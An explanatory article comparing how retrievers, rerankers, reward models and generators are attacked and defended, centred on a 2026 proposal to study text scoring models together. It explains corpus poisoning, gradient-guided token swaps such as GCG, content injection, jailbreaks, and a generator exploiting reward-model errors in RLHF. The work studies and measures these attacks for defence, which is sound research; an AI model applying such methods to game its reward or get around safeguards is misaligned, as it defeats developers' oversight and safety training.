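# Should adversarial robustness be studied per application or across the pipeline? Retrievers, rerankers, reward models and generators

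## Retrievers, rerankers, reward models and generators, and the text attacks on them

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine learning model keeps giving correct outputs when an input is designed to make it fail. The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces the problem from spam filters, against which researchers demonstrated such inputs in 2004, to image classifiers, where a change too small for a person to notice can switch the label. Text is harder to attack in this respect because a word can't be adjusted slightly the way a pixel's brightness can, so an attacker has to search among whole characters, words and sentences.

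One product may now contain several language models with different roles. A retriever finds documents, a reranker puts the best of them in order, and a generator writes the answer. A reward model grades the generator's answers during training. Researchers have mostly studied attacks on these roles separately and under separate names: corpus poisoning (planting passages in a searchable collection to come up for chosen queries), reward hacking (raising a reward model's score without improving the response) and jailbreaks (prompts that get a generator to produce what its developer trained it to refuse). Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) argue in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* that this division obscures weaknesses the roles share. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what each model computes.

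### One query through the pipeline

Suppose a person asks whether caffeine is a narcotic. A generator could answer from what it learned in training. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system first looks up passages and gives them to the generator along with the question. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split Wikipedia into 21 million 100-word passages, and their system retrieved five or ten of these per question during training.

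The retriever makes the first cut. A dense retriever turns any text into a vector, a long list of numbers that fixes the text's position in a space. In the models that Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) present in *Qwen3 Embedding*, the list has between 1,024 and 4,096 entries. The retriever's score for a passage is the cosine similarity between the vector of the query, $\mathbf{q}$, and the vector of the passage, $\mathbf{d}$:

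$$s(q,d)=\frac{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{d}}{\lVert\mathbf{q}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert}$$

The score is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. (Lewis and colleagues use the dot product without dividing by the lengths.) Training moves queries closer to relevant passages and further from irrelevant ones. Since a passage's vector does not depend on the query, the system can compute all the passage vectors in advance, which makes it practical to search millions of passages. The drawback is that the model never processes the query and the passage together.

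A reranker does process them together. It takes the two as one continuous input and returns a single relevance score,

$$r(q,d)=f_\theta(q,d)$$

where $f_\theta$ is a language model with parameters $\theta$. Every word of the passage can then interact with every word of the query, so the estimate is usually better, but the model has to run afresh for each pair. That is why rerankers work on short lists. Nogueira and Cho (2019), in *Passage Re-ranking with BERT*, describe the standard arrangement: a cheap method fetches perhaps a thousand documents, the reranker scores each of them, and the top ten or fifty go on to the component that writes the answer. Tamber and colleagues found it too expensive to rerank a collection of 8.8 million passages and reranked the top 100 instead. Lewis and colleagues had no reranker at all and got strong results without one. Current systems often include it,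 though. One example is the search tool for physics papers in *Towards Retrieval Augmented Generation in High-Energy and Astroparticle Physics* (2026), where a small reranker refines the candidate list.

Despite their different formulas, a retriever and a reranker can begin as the same network and differ only in how later training adapts it to produce a score. Zhang and colleagues built both from the same Qwen3 language models, in the same three sizes. For the reranker, they put the query and the passage into a prompt and compare how likely the model is to continue with "yes" or "no".

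Last comes the generator, which produces the answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the query $q$, a retrieved passage $z$ and the tokens it has already written. The probability of a whole answer $y$ is the product of these steps:

$$p(y\mid q,z)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}p_\theta(y_i\mid q,z,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

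In one version of their system, Lewis and colleagues compute this product for each retrieved passage and add up the results, weighting each by the probability that the retriever gave the passage. To change the answer, a planted passage therefore has to both receive enough weight from the retriever and influence the generator's output. If the retriever gives it no weight, it cannot affect the answer.

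A generator can also score text. An LLM judge is a generator prompted to give a grade. In *Illusions of Relevance*, Tamber and Lin (2025) had GPT-4o and a small Llama model grade passages for relevance from 0 to 3.

### Where the reward model sits

The developer used the reward model only to train the generator, months before the caffeine question was asked. The training method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and its best-known description is OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

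The OpenAI team began by showing people a prompt with between four and nine responses and asking them to rank the responses. They then took a language model, removed the final layer that produces next-token probabilities, and trained the rest to output one number, the reward $r_\theta(x,y)$ for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. For each pair in which people preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the training minimises

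$$-\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ converts the gap between the two rewards into a probability that a person would prefer the first. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook treatment, identifies this as the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, which dates from 1952. If the two rewards are equal, the predicted probability is 0.5. If the preferred response is ahead by 2, it is about 0.88. Only the gap matters: adding 10 to every reward would change nothing in the loss.

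Next the generator itself goes through training. It writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the generator to raise

$$r_\theta(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi^{\mathrm{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

on average. Here $\pi^{\mathrm{RL}}$ is the generator in training and $\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the version it started from. The second term charges a price, set by $\beta$, for drifting away from the starting point. The OpenAI team added it because a generator that pushes too hard on the reward can overshoot, gaining reward while the responses stop getting better.

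That could happen even without an outside attacker. The people who ranked responses for OpenAI agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of people whose rankings they weren't trained on about 70% of the time. A reward model only approximates human preference, and RLHF steadily pushes the generator toward exploiting its errors. Tamber and colleagues therefore treat the generator in training as an adversary of the reward model. Its updates favor the same errors an attacker would look for, though it has no intention to deceive.

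Reward models are used in answering a user's question only in best-of-*n* selection, where a system generates several responses and returns the one that the reward model scores highest.

### Four ways to alter a text

A text attack needs a way to propose edits and a way to decide which ones to keep. In research on scoring models, attacks aim to give a text a higher score than it deserves. The attacker might edit a passage about trees until the retriever ranks it first for the caffeine query, or edit a response that people rejected until the reward model scores it above the one they chose. Researchers run these attacks mainly to measure robustness. A model that fails after 200 edits is more robust than one that fails after 20. The attack families differ mainly in where the proposed edits come from.

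*Simple string edits* require no knowledge of language. Tamber and colleagues insert, delete and swap characters, and duplicate, delete and swap words. Because these edits are crude, the attack's success depends on the search. At each step, the procedure makes 16 variants of each of 16 versions of the text, scores all 256 with the model, and keeps the best 16 for the next step, for up to 512 steps. Tamber and colleagues deliberately use a large attack budget (the number of steps and variants), because a model can look much more robust than it is if the attack stops early.

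*Gradient-guided token swaps* use the model's gradients to choose replacements instead of proposing them blindly. The method goes back to *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which changed a few characters in news stories to make a classifier put them in the wrong category. A passage of 50 tokens with a vocabulary of 30,000 has about 1.5 million possible single-token swaps, and trying each would mean running the model 1.5 million times. *HotFlip* estimates the effect of all of them from one forward and one backward pass.

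The backward pass yields a gradient $\mathbf{g}$ for each position in the text: a vector that shows how the score would respond to small movements of the embedding there, the embedding being the vector that represents a token inside the model. If the current token has embedding $\mathbf{e}_a$ and a candidate has embedding $\mathbf{e}_b$, the estimated change in the score is

$$\Delta \approx (\mathbf{e}_b-\mathbf{e}_a)\cdot\mathbf{g}$$

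Suppose embeddings have only two entries. The gradient is (0.4, −0.2), the current token is (1, 0), and the two candidates are (0, 1) and (2, 1).

- For (0, 1), the difference from the current token is (−1, 1), and the estimate is −1 × 0.4 + 1 × (−0.2) = −0.6.
- For (2, 1), the difference is (1, 1), and the estimate is 1 × 0.4 + 1 × (−0.2) = +0.2.

An attacker who wants a higher score would try the candidate (2, 1) and ignore the other. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) uses the same expression but picks the most negative value, because the aim there is to lower a loss.

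The estimate can be wrong because it assumes that the score changes linearly between the current token and its replacement, when the score may curve a good deal over that distance. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which therefore uses the gradient only to draw up a shortlist. At every position open to change, the algorithm lists the most promising replacements. It then draws a random sample from all the lists, runs the model on each sampled swap to get the true score, makes the best swap and starts again. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, picked one position in advance and considered swaps only there. Zou and colleagues found that searching all positions at once worked far better for the same amount of computation.

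GCG targets generators, which do not output a relevance score. The attacker instead uses as the score the probability that the generator's response opens with a chosen phrase, such as one that agrees to the request. The generator's formula above gives this probability directly. Tamber and colleagues point out that such attacks are therefore also a form of score maximisation, although they leave generators out of their own training experiments.

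*Swaps proposed by a masked language model* are meant to keep the text readable. A masked language model learns by filling in blanks. The attacker blanks out a word, takes the replacements that this model rates as plausible in context, and keeps whichever raises the target's score most. The results are much more readable than those of gradient-guided swaps, which tend to leave gibberish that a filter for improbable text has some chance of catching. However, the attack's success is harder to measure, because after a hundred plausible swaps a passage about trees may have drifted toward coffee, and part of its higher score for the caffeine query could then be justified. Tamber and colleagues concede a similar point about single swaps, saying that a small rise in score may mean little.

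*Content injection* involves hardly any search. Tamber and Lin distinguish three forms. In sentence injection, the attacker inserts an unrelated sentence, such as an advertisement, into a relevant passage. In query injection, the attacker inserts the user's whole query into a passage about something else. In keyword injection, the attacker inserts only the query's main terms into such a passage, a technique descended from the keyword stuffing that troubled early search engines. The insertion can go at the start, in the middle or at the end. Tamber and colleagues later added a version in which a language model writes the insertion so that it blends in. They also tested sentence injection against reward models by inserting the unrelated sentence into a good response.

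Injection relies on a different failure from the other families. Edits and swaps raise the score of a worthless text by exploiting oddities in how the model computes it. A passage with an injected sentence still contains the answer, but the model does not penalize the passage for the rest of its content, so the advertisement ranks at the top of the results along with the answer.

### What the attacker can see

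NIST sorts attacks by what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture and parameters. Few real attackers know this much, and NIST says the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit inputs and observe outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between, as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters.

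Of the four families, only gradient-guided swaps need white-box access, because computing the gradient requires the model's parameters. String edits and masked-model swaps need only the model's scores, and content injection often doesn't need even those. For sentence injection, an attacker only needs to find a passage that already ranks well or have a language model write one.

"Black-box" covers a wide range of access, however. NIST separates attacks that use the model's numerical scores from attacks that use only its final decisions. The search procedure of Tamber and colleagues uses scores, and a full run needs about 131,000 of them per text. That is feasible in a laboratory, but someone who plants a page on the web sees at most where it ranks, and would have trouble submitting a page 131,000 times. According to NIST, recent black-box attacks on classifiers typically use fewer than a thousand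 queries. The generator in RLHF gets more feedback than the web spammer, because it receives a numerical reward for every response it writes throughout training.

An attacker without access to the target can also build or download a substitute model, run a white-box attack on it, and hope that the resulting text works on the target too. Whether it does is an empirical question, and one that is easy to confuse with two others.

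### Recurrence, example transfer and defence transfer

People who say language models share a vulnerability may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

They may mean *attack recurrence*, where the same method works when someone reruns it against a different role. HotFlip is the clearest case. Wallace and colleagues applied a search derived from it to sentiment classifiers, models that answer questions about a paragraph, and the generator GPT-2, and had to change only the loss function between tasks. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) then applied it to dense retrievers in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, replacing the loss with a passage's average similarity to a set of queries. It worked, to varying degrees, on every dense retriever they tried.

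*Example transfer*, a stronger claim, holds when a finished text fools a model it was not made for. Zhong and colleagues tested this too, and passages made for one retriever almost never worked on another, even a close relative. So an attack method can work on many models even when the texts it produces do not transfer. A gradient-guided search follows the gradients of one particular model, which lets it succeed on many models in turn but probably also makes its output useless on others. Example transfer does sometimes occur, however. Zou and colleagues optimised prompts against several open models at once, and some of those prompts also worked on commercial chatbots that they had no inside access to.

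Zhong and colleagues also report that their passages transfer across domains, with passages optimised on general-knowledge questions being retrieved for questions about finance. That experiment used new queries and a new collection but the same retriever, so it does not show whether a text made for one model fools another.

*Defence transfer* is the claim that a defence helps against attacks, or in roles, it wasn't designed for. The usual defence is adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked inputs so that it learns to resist them. Tamber and colleagues use "robustness transfer" to mean both that training against one family of attack protects against others and that the same kind of training is similarly effective in each role. Developers still have to carry out that training in each role, because hardening a retriever does not protect a reward model with separate parameters.

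Recurrence is enough to justify a common set of tests. Example transfer matters to a real attacker who has planted one page and needs it to get past several models, while defence transfer matters to a developer deciding how to spend a training budget.

### Role, application or assembled system

Research on adversarial robustness could be organised around any of three units. Tamber and colleagues favour the model's role, defined broadly. They argue that retrievers, rerankers and reward models are all text scoring models, so researchers should attack and defend them with one set of methods and count it as a failure when a worse text outscores a better one.

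Robustness could also be studied one application at a time, together with that application's attacker. A spammer who wants a page to rank first for a health query and a generator that drifts toward high-reward responses in RLHF both exploit a scoring model, but they differ in access, budget and objective. A defence that suits one may be irrelevant to the other.

The last candidate is the whole system. A planted passage on caffeine harms the user only if the retriever finds it, the reranker keeps it and the generator repeats it. Testing a single component can't show whether all three happen to the same passage.

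## The case for studying all text scoring models together

Developers train retrievers, rerankers and reward models to do nearly the same task, giving the best of several texts the highest score. Tamber and colleagues (ICML 2026) argue that if the models learn similar tasks in similar ways, they are probably open to similar attacks.

### A shared training objective

In their experiments, a training example for a retriever or reranker consists of a query, one relevant passage and seven irrelevant ones. For a reward model, it consists of a prompt, one response that people chose and one that they rejected. All three models minimise the same loss. If $s^+$ is the score of the better text and $s^-_1,\dots,s^-_n$ are the scores of the worse ones, the loss is

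$$-\log\frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau}+\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{s^-_j/\tau}}$$

Training pushes the fraction toward 1, which requires the better text to score well above the rest. The temperature $\tau$ sets how large the gap must be. A reward model compares the better text with only one worse text, so $n=1$. With $\tau=1$, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{s^+}$ gives $\sigma(s^+-s^-)$, the Bradley-Terry formula used in RLHF. A reward model is therefore trained with the same kind of loss as a reranker, but with one worse text per example instead of seven.

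The architectures overlap less completely. Tamber and colleagues build both their reranker and their reward model by replacing a language model's final layer with one that outputs a single number. Their retriever is a smaller, older kind of network, with about 110 million parameters, that turns the passage into a vector without reading the query. So the argument from similarity is strongest for rerankers and reward models, and somewhat weaker for retrievers.

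### Attacks that spread and defences that didn't

Researchers have carried a few attack ideas from one model role to another, often under a new name. They used gradient-guided swaps against news classifiers and later against retrievers and chatbots. TextFooler and BERT-Attack, which replace words with plausible alternatives, began as attacks on text classifiers, and PRADA later did much the same to ranking models. Prompt injection, which slips instructions into a generator's input, has a close relative in search called content injection. The attacks differ between roles mainly in which number the attacker tries to change.

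Defences have not spread in the same way. One team, for example, trained generators to resist GCG prompts but did not check whether they also resisted word swaps proposed by a masked language model. Work on more robust ranking models has focused on synonym substitution. We have good reason to distrust a defence tested against only one kind of attack. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that attacks adapted to each defence got past more than 50 defences published at leading machine learning venues.

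When Tamber and colleagues compared the roles side by side, they found several things that nobody seemed to have tried:

- They knew of no work that trained retrievers or rerankers to resist gradient-guided swaps, although Zhong and colleagues had shown in 2023 that such swaps work on retrievers.
- No one had trained any text scoring model against content injection, and no one had even tested content injection on reward models.
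- Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a form of adversarial training that shifts the token embeddings by small continuous amounts instead of swapping words. Researchers had used it to harden generators, but had not studied it as a way to make retrievers, rerankers or reward models robust.
- The designers of several sturdier reward models had not tested them against the standard attack families. One of these methods trains on unrelated responses and another on paraphrases.

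A gap in the literature is only weak evidence that the gap is worth filling. Perhaps nobody tested a given attack on reward models because no real adversary would use it there. The case for filling the gap on content injection is stronger than for the others, because Tamber and Lin had already found the weakness in retrievers, rerankers and LLM judges, and because training against swaps did not reliably protect against injection.

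### The ordering test

To test different roles with one set of methods, researchers need a definition of failure that fits all of them. Tamber and colleagues propose that a worse text must never outscore a better one. Let $t^+$ be a text that people judged relevant or preferred, $t^-$ one that they judged irrelevant or rejected, and $A(t^-)$ the set of all texts that the attacker could make from $t^-$ within the attack budget. The model passes if

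$$s(q,t')<s(q,t^+)\quad\text{for every }t'\in A(t^-)$$

where $q$ is the query or prompt. Suppose a good passage on caffeine scores 0.82 and a passage about trees scores 0.31. If any sequence of allowed edits takes the trees passage to 0.83, the model has failed. Since the set of possible edits is far too large to search completely, an attack can prove that a model fails but can't prove that it passes.

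The advantage of this test is that nobody has to judge whether the edited text is harmful, because people decided which text was better before the attack began. The search benchmark's assessors had graded each passage from 0 to 3, and the preference data's annotators had picked one response over the others. Whether the edit adds an advertisement, a slur or gibberish, it counts as a failure if the edited text scores above one that people judged better. Tamber and colleagues call this approach content-agnostic.

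That is a fair description for search. With reward models, though, the labels already reflect a view of harm, because annotators often reject a response for being unsafe. The researcher running the attack doesn't have to decide what is harmful, but the annotators' mistakes carry over into the test. Tamber and colleagues limit this problem by dropping every prompt on which any of the models they evaluate already prefers a rejected response. This also keeps ordinary errors from counting as successful attacks.

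The test varies more in practice than the inequality suggests. An edited passage has to outscore the whole collection to fool the retriever, but only a short list to fool the reranker, and an edited response has to outscore just one other to fool the reward model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) discuss this kind of mismatch in tests of generators in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, and argue that two attack success rates are comparable only if the quantities behind them are comparable and each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity. They liken a careless reading of such rates to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under the old one. By that standard, a success rate of 94% on a reranker and 93% on a reward model would not show that the two are equally robust. Comparing a model with a hardened version of itself is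 safer, and is mostly what Tamber and colleagues do.

### Why failure is hard to define for generators

The ordering test looks most attractive when compared with the alternatives for generators. An image classifier has a short list of possible answers, so researchers can check whether an attack changed the answer. A generator can write responses of any length, and Schwinn and colleagues explain why this makes an attack's success hard to define. People disagree about what is harmful. Many responses fall between a refusal and real help, such as one that agrees to the request and then gets everything wrong. No simple distance between two texts captures how much their meanings differ. Developers also have different aims for their models. Some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a security failure, although some models do this without any attack because their developers never trained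 them not to.

Early studies looked for set phrases in the response. Most researchers now use an LLM judge, which has its own problems. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a follow-up from Schwinn's group, people labelled 6,642 responses from attacks on four open models, after an automatic judge had flagged every response as harmful. The labellers considered only 1,437 (about 22%) harmful. On a balanced selection of these responses, four other judges did little better than chance on average. Combining judges didn't solve the problem because they tended to make the same mistakes.

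These figures describe difficult cases, since people labelled only responses that the first judge had flagged. They don't show how well judges do on the plain refusals that make up most of a generator's output under attack. But attackers who try many times are likely to run into the difficult cases. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, and an attack collects 1,000 responses. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success is $1-0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%, even if the generator never writes anything harmful. Best-of-N, an attack that samples up to 10,000 responses per request, benefits from these errors. In one comparison, it appeared to be the most successful attack, but it was the least successful once the team corrected for false positives.

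Tamber and colleagues bring generators under the same description by taking the log-likelihood of a target output $y^*$ as the score of a prompt $x$, as GCG in effect does:

$$s(x)=\log p_\theta(y^*\mid x) $$

The same score also works for other attack families. Tamber and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 3 (27B) an offensive multiple-choice question with three one-word answers. They obtained each answer with a different family of edits, using at most 84 edits for each.

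The unified view therefore extends to generators as a way to run attacks, but it is incomplete as a definition of failure. The target has no second text to outscore, and the formula doesn't specify how likely a bad answer may become before the model has failed. The target can also be a poor stand-in for harm. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that one could define undesirable behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus", which would be precise but measure nothing of interest. An agreeable opening phrase is a much better target, but a generator can write it and then fail to help.

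Tamber and colleagues do not extend the training to generators, but they suggest that future work could build on earlier methods that trained generators on pairs of safe and unsafe responses. The training would add the constraint that edits to a prompt must not make the safe response less likely and the unsafe one more likely. This would restore an ordering between two texts, but someone would have to label responses as safe or unsafe, and the ordering test was meant to avoid that labeling. Their broader claim that text scoring is a principled way to study the robustness of language models in general therefore goes further than their experiments.

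### Whether the worse text stays worse

The ordering test assumes that a text people judged worse is still worse after the attacker has edited it. Tamber and colleagues keep the original label however many edits the search makes. This seems safe for random character edits, since gibberish doesn't answer a question. It is less safe for masked-model swaps, which can change a text's meaning while keeping it readable.

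One of their own examples shows the difficulty. A prompt asks for a guide to building a program that invents racial slurs. The chosen response is a refusal, and the rejected one is an eight-step guide. The attack makes 195 masked-model swaps from step six onward, after which the reward model scores the guide above the refusal. But the edited steps now include instructions to check that the output isn't a slur and to make the program almost useless, and they end with a warning that generating racist content is illegal. The original had some mild cautions near the end, which the attack strengthened.

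The reward model is probably still wrong, because the first five steps are unchanged. But the response has improved by the annotators' standard, so some of the increase in its score is justified. This drift happens because the search keeps any change that raises the score, and making a bad response less bad is one way to raise it. The better the reward model, the more often the search should improve the response in this way.

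Researchers on text classifiers ran into a version of this problem years ago. They typically counted an attack as valid only if human readers would still give the edited text its original label, which is the definition in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023). Whether readers agree that an edit is valid depends partly on how they are asked. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) recommends asking directly whether the edit preserved the meaning, because people may call two sentences "similar" when only a few words differ, even if those words change the meaning. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) asked raters about individual word swaps, and they generally disagreed that the new word kept the meaning. Taking the top 48 or 50 suggestions of a masked language model worked badly without a further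 check on similarity, since a word can fit its context and still mean something else.

The ordering test allows more drift in meaning than those classifier attacks could, because the edited text only has to remain worse than its rival. After 128 swaps, the passage about trees that fools the reranker has become a confused account of coffee poisoning. An assessor might raise its grade from 0 to 1, the grade for passages that are related to the query but don't answer it, but it still shouldn't rank first. Reward models leave less room for drift, particularly when the rejected response was only slightly worse to begin with.

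Tamber and colleagues partly answer this objection, because for their main measurements they count complete reversals of the order rather than small rises in score, and record how many edits each reversal took. This helps because most reversals come early. Against the reward model without adversarial training, the masked-model attack needed about 49 edits on average. But a hardened model forces the attacker to make more edits, so the test becomes less trustworthy as the model becomes more robust. The large attack budget that Tamber and colleagues need to expose weak defences also leaves more room for drift.

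People could settle this question by comparing each successful edited text with the text it outscored. The reward model evaluation covers 100 prompts with three rejected responses each, so this would take at most 300 comparisons per model and attack.

A related risk arises in training. For string edits, gradient-guided swaps and inserted sentences, Tamber and colleagues add a penalty whenever an edited text $t'$ outscores the original $t$:

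$$\max\big(0,\;s(q,t')-s(q,t)\big)^2$$

If the penalty is zero and the model already orders the unedited texts correctly, then $s(q,t')\le s(q,t^-)<s(q,t^+)$, so the model passes the ordering test. But the constraint is stricter than the test. It penalises the trees passage for rising from 0.31 to 0.35, even though the good passage scores 0.82, and it penalises a rise even when the edit has made the text better. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, found that this can matter. When they made small changes that altered an input's true class according to human labellers, classifiers trained to be robust kept giving the old answer. Defences against the usual attacks made this opposite failure worse.

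The danger is probably small here. Each training edit is a single step, and few random typos or gradient-guided swaps improve a passage. The hardened models also scored about as well as before on ordinary benchmarks, although those benchmarks don't specifically measure sensitivity to small improvements.

### Whether every rise in score is a failure

For sentence injection, Tamber and colleagues use a different criterion. They insert an unrelated sentence $u$ into a good text and count a success for the attacker whenever

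$$s(q,\,t^+\!\oplus u)>s(q,\,t^+)$$

where $\oplus$ stands for insertion. No one has labelled the altered text as worse than the original. Tamber and colleagues reason that irrelevant text in a passage or response is unwanted by definition.

For search, the grading scale supports their view. A grade of 3 is for passages dedicated to the query, while a grade of 2 allows the answer to be hidden among extraneous information, so adding an advertisement should lower the grade if it changes it at all. In an even clearer example, a reward model scored a polite refusal higher after they added a line at the top in which the responding model appears to announce that someone has jailbroken it.

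Counting *any* rise is harsh, however. If an inserted sentence caused only tiny random changes in a model's score, about half of all insertions would raise it, giving a success rate of about 50%. Such a model is flawed, since it should have lowered the passage's score, but it isn't biased toward advertisements. In the models without adversarial training, the rate was below a third in every role, so an insertion lowered the score more often than it raised it. It would be useful to know how much scores rose as well as how often.

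The criterion is also less clear-cut when a language model writes the insertion, because the prompt lets the model rephrase the random sentence or add to it slightly, and a sentence that gains some link to the topic is no longer quite unrelated. Tamber and Lin noted this problem in their earlier paper. In a study by Parry and colleagues, rewriting promotional text in this way lowered a passage's rank less, but often because the rewrite linked the promotion superficially to the topic and diluted its message.

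Tamber and Lin measured success by outcome. For retrievers and rerankers, they checked whether the altered passage ranked first or in the top five, which is closer to what a searcher would notice. For LLM judges, they reported how often the passage got a 3 and how often it got at least a 2. Counting 2s as successes is hard to defend for sentence injection, because a judge that gives a 2 to a good answer with an advertisement attached may be following the scale. Tamber and colleagues later describe a 2 as more appropriate than a 3 in such a case. GPT-4o gave at least a 2 more than 90% of the time, but a 3 only about 30% to 60% of the time. The second range is the better estimate of how often the attack succeeded.

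### Responses that nobody has labelled

The ordering test needs a labelled text to start from, but the generator in RLHF writes new responses throughout training, and no annotator has ranked them. Tamber and colleagues treat this generator as the reward model's main adversary, yet their test can't detect when it has fooled the reward model. To find out whether hardened reward models led to better generators, they too relied on an LLM judge, using Gemini 3 Flash to compare the generators' responses.

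Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, accept the need for an outside judge from the start. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a generator to write responses that one reward model likes and another dislikes. An attack succeeds if it produces two responses such that

$$R_\theta(x,y_1)>R_\theta(x,y_2)\quad\text{while}\quad R_{\text{gold}}(x,y_1)<R_{\text{gold}}(x,y_2)$$

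Here $R_\theta$ is the reward model under attack and $R_{\text{gold}}$ is true quality. This definition covers any response, including those produced in RLHF, and it handles drift because the judge evaluates the final text. In simulations, a larger reward model can serve as the gold standard. With real reward models, researchers must use people or LLM judges instead, and the measured success rate depends on which they choose. When Adv-RM attacked a 70-billion-parameter reward model from Nvidia, the success rate was 83% when judged by human annotators, 71% by DeepSeek-R1 and 24% by Llama 405B. For TextFooler against another reward model, the rates were 20%, 56% and 2%, respectively.

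Some of the disagreement comes from the procedure. An LLM judge's preference counted only if it stayed the same when the two responses were swapped, so an inconsistent judge lowers the rate. The human figures come from about 50 samples per method. Bukharin and colleagues add that their attacks may also fool the LLM judges, which would make the low figures underestimates. Still, a threefold difference between judges is larger than many of the improvements that robustness papers report.

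Schwinn and colleagues want academic researchers to do more work on problems where success is easy to measure, even if the problems are artificial. They suggest testing whether an attack can make a generator use slurs, which software can detect much more easily than harm in general. They also propose training a model to reveal a key only when it receives a hidden trigger, so that researchers know in advance that a successful attack exists. They write about generators and don't discuss retrievers or reward models, but the ordering test is a similar simplification, and it has the advantage of using models that people deploy.

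Schwinn and colleagues also set out the case against their own position. Real attackers have to get past input filters, output filters and monitoring as well as the model, and simplified tests leave out those defences. Image classifiers that resisted small pixel changes in the laboratory could still fail when someone changed the colours. More recently, researchers found that putting a harmful request in the past tense was enough to get most leading generators to comply, a weakness that automated attacks had missed. They therefore recommend simple objectives as a complement to work on realistic attacks, and don't want every study to adopt them. Tamber and colleagues left out some attack methods, including PRADA's way of choosing synonyms, and say that testing every known attack is not achievable.

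## The case for studying each application with its own attacker

Nobody can test every attack, so researchers have to choose which ones to test. Tamber and colleagues choose by the kind of edit, such as typos, token swaps or inserted sentences. Security researchers instead start from the attacker, asking who would attack the system, what that person can see and change, how much money or effort each attempt takes, and what the attacker gains by succeeding. The answers make up a *threat model*, and on this view a robustness score means very little without one.

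### The rules of the game

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) made this argument about image classifiers in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. By then, more than 50 papers had adopted roughly the same rules, in which the attacker gets a randomly chosen image, may alter it only slightly, and wins if the classifier mislabels it. Many of these papers cited security as their motivation, but Gilmer and colleagues couldn't find a compelling example of a real product whose attackers would have to keep their changes invisible. In one common example, the attacker subtly alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. The attacker could get the same result without any knowledge of machine learning by knocking the sign over.

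They ask researchers to state the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted inputs, and whether the attacker and defender take turns. The permitted inputs matter a great deal for text. An email spammer, for example, can write any message that still delivers the advertisement, and doesn't have to start by editing a randomly chosen email.

Tamber and colleagues run attacks with edits and swaps in which the attacker starts with an irrelevant passage and changes it until it ranks first. The result doesn't have to advertise anything. When a passage about trees becomes a muddle about coffee poisoning and ranks first, it exposes a flaw in the reranker, but it is useless to a spammer, who would do better to write a decent page about caffeine and add a link. Sentence injection is closer to a real threat because the advertisement is still in the text after the attack.

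Gilmer and colleagues also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary, unmodified inputs and waits for the model to get one wrong. Many of the defences they reviewed lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs, which makes this attack easier. The reward model evaluation by Tamber and colleagues leaves this attack out by design, because it uses only prompts that every model already ranked correctly. It therefore excludes the errors that a generator in training could exploit without any search.

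Gilmer and colleagues showed how much the rules matter by attacking the best defence then available for a classifier of handwritten digits, which nobody had broken under the usual rules. They changed only the background pixels, by any amount, so that a person could still read every digit. The classifier's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing random lines across the image also fooled it, with a median of six attempts and no knowledge of the model. They conclude that "increasing robustness has no clear relationship to security" when the attacker's limits are uncertain.

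The history behind that defence is a reason for caution about the ordering test. Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, had helped introduce small pixel changes as a toy problem that would be easy to score, hoping that solutions would carry over to harder problems. The best solutions optimised the score directly and did not carry over. Goodfellow still defends such work as basic research. Testing whether a worse text can outscore a better one is also a simplified problem, and success on it could be just as narrow.

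### From images to text

Text researchers inherited the idea that a good attack is invisible. Chen, Gao and colleagues challenged it in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (2022), but *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) still lists it as a necessary condition, while admitting that it is harder to enforce for text. Text attacks can be used for security, general evaluation, explaining a model's behaviour or producing extra training data, and Chen and colleagues complain that most work mixes these purposes. They want security papers to test attacks on security tasks, and built a benchmark called Advbench for this. According to *Q-FAKER* (2025), which uses the benchmark, its tasks include detecting disinformation, toxicity, spam and sensitive information. In tasks like these, the attacker rarely needs to hide the edits. Gilmer and colleagues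 praise an earlier study of spammers who deliberately misspelled words that filters look for. Readers could see the misspellings but still read the advertisement.

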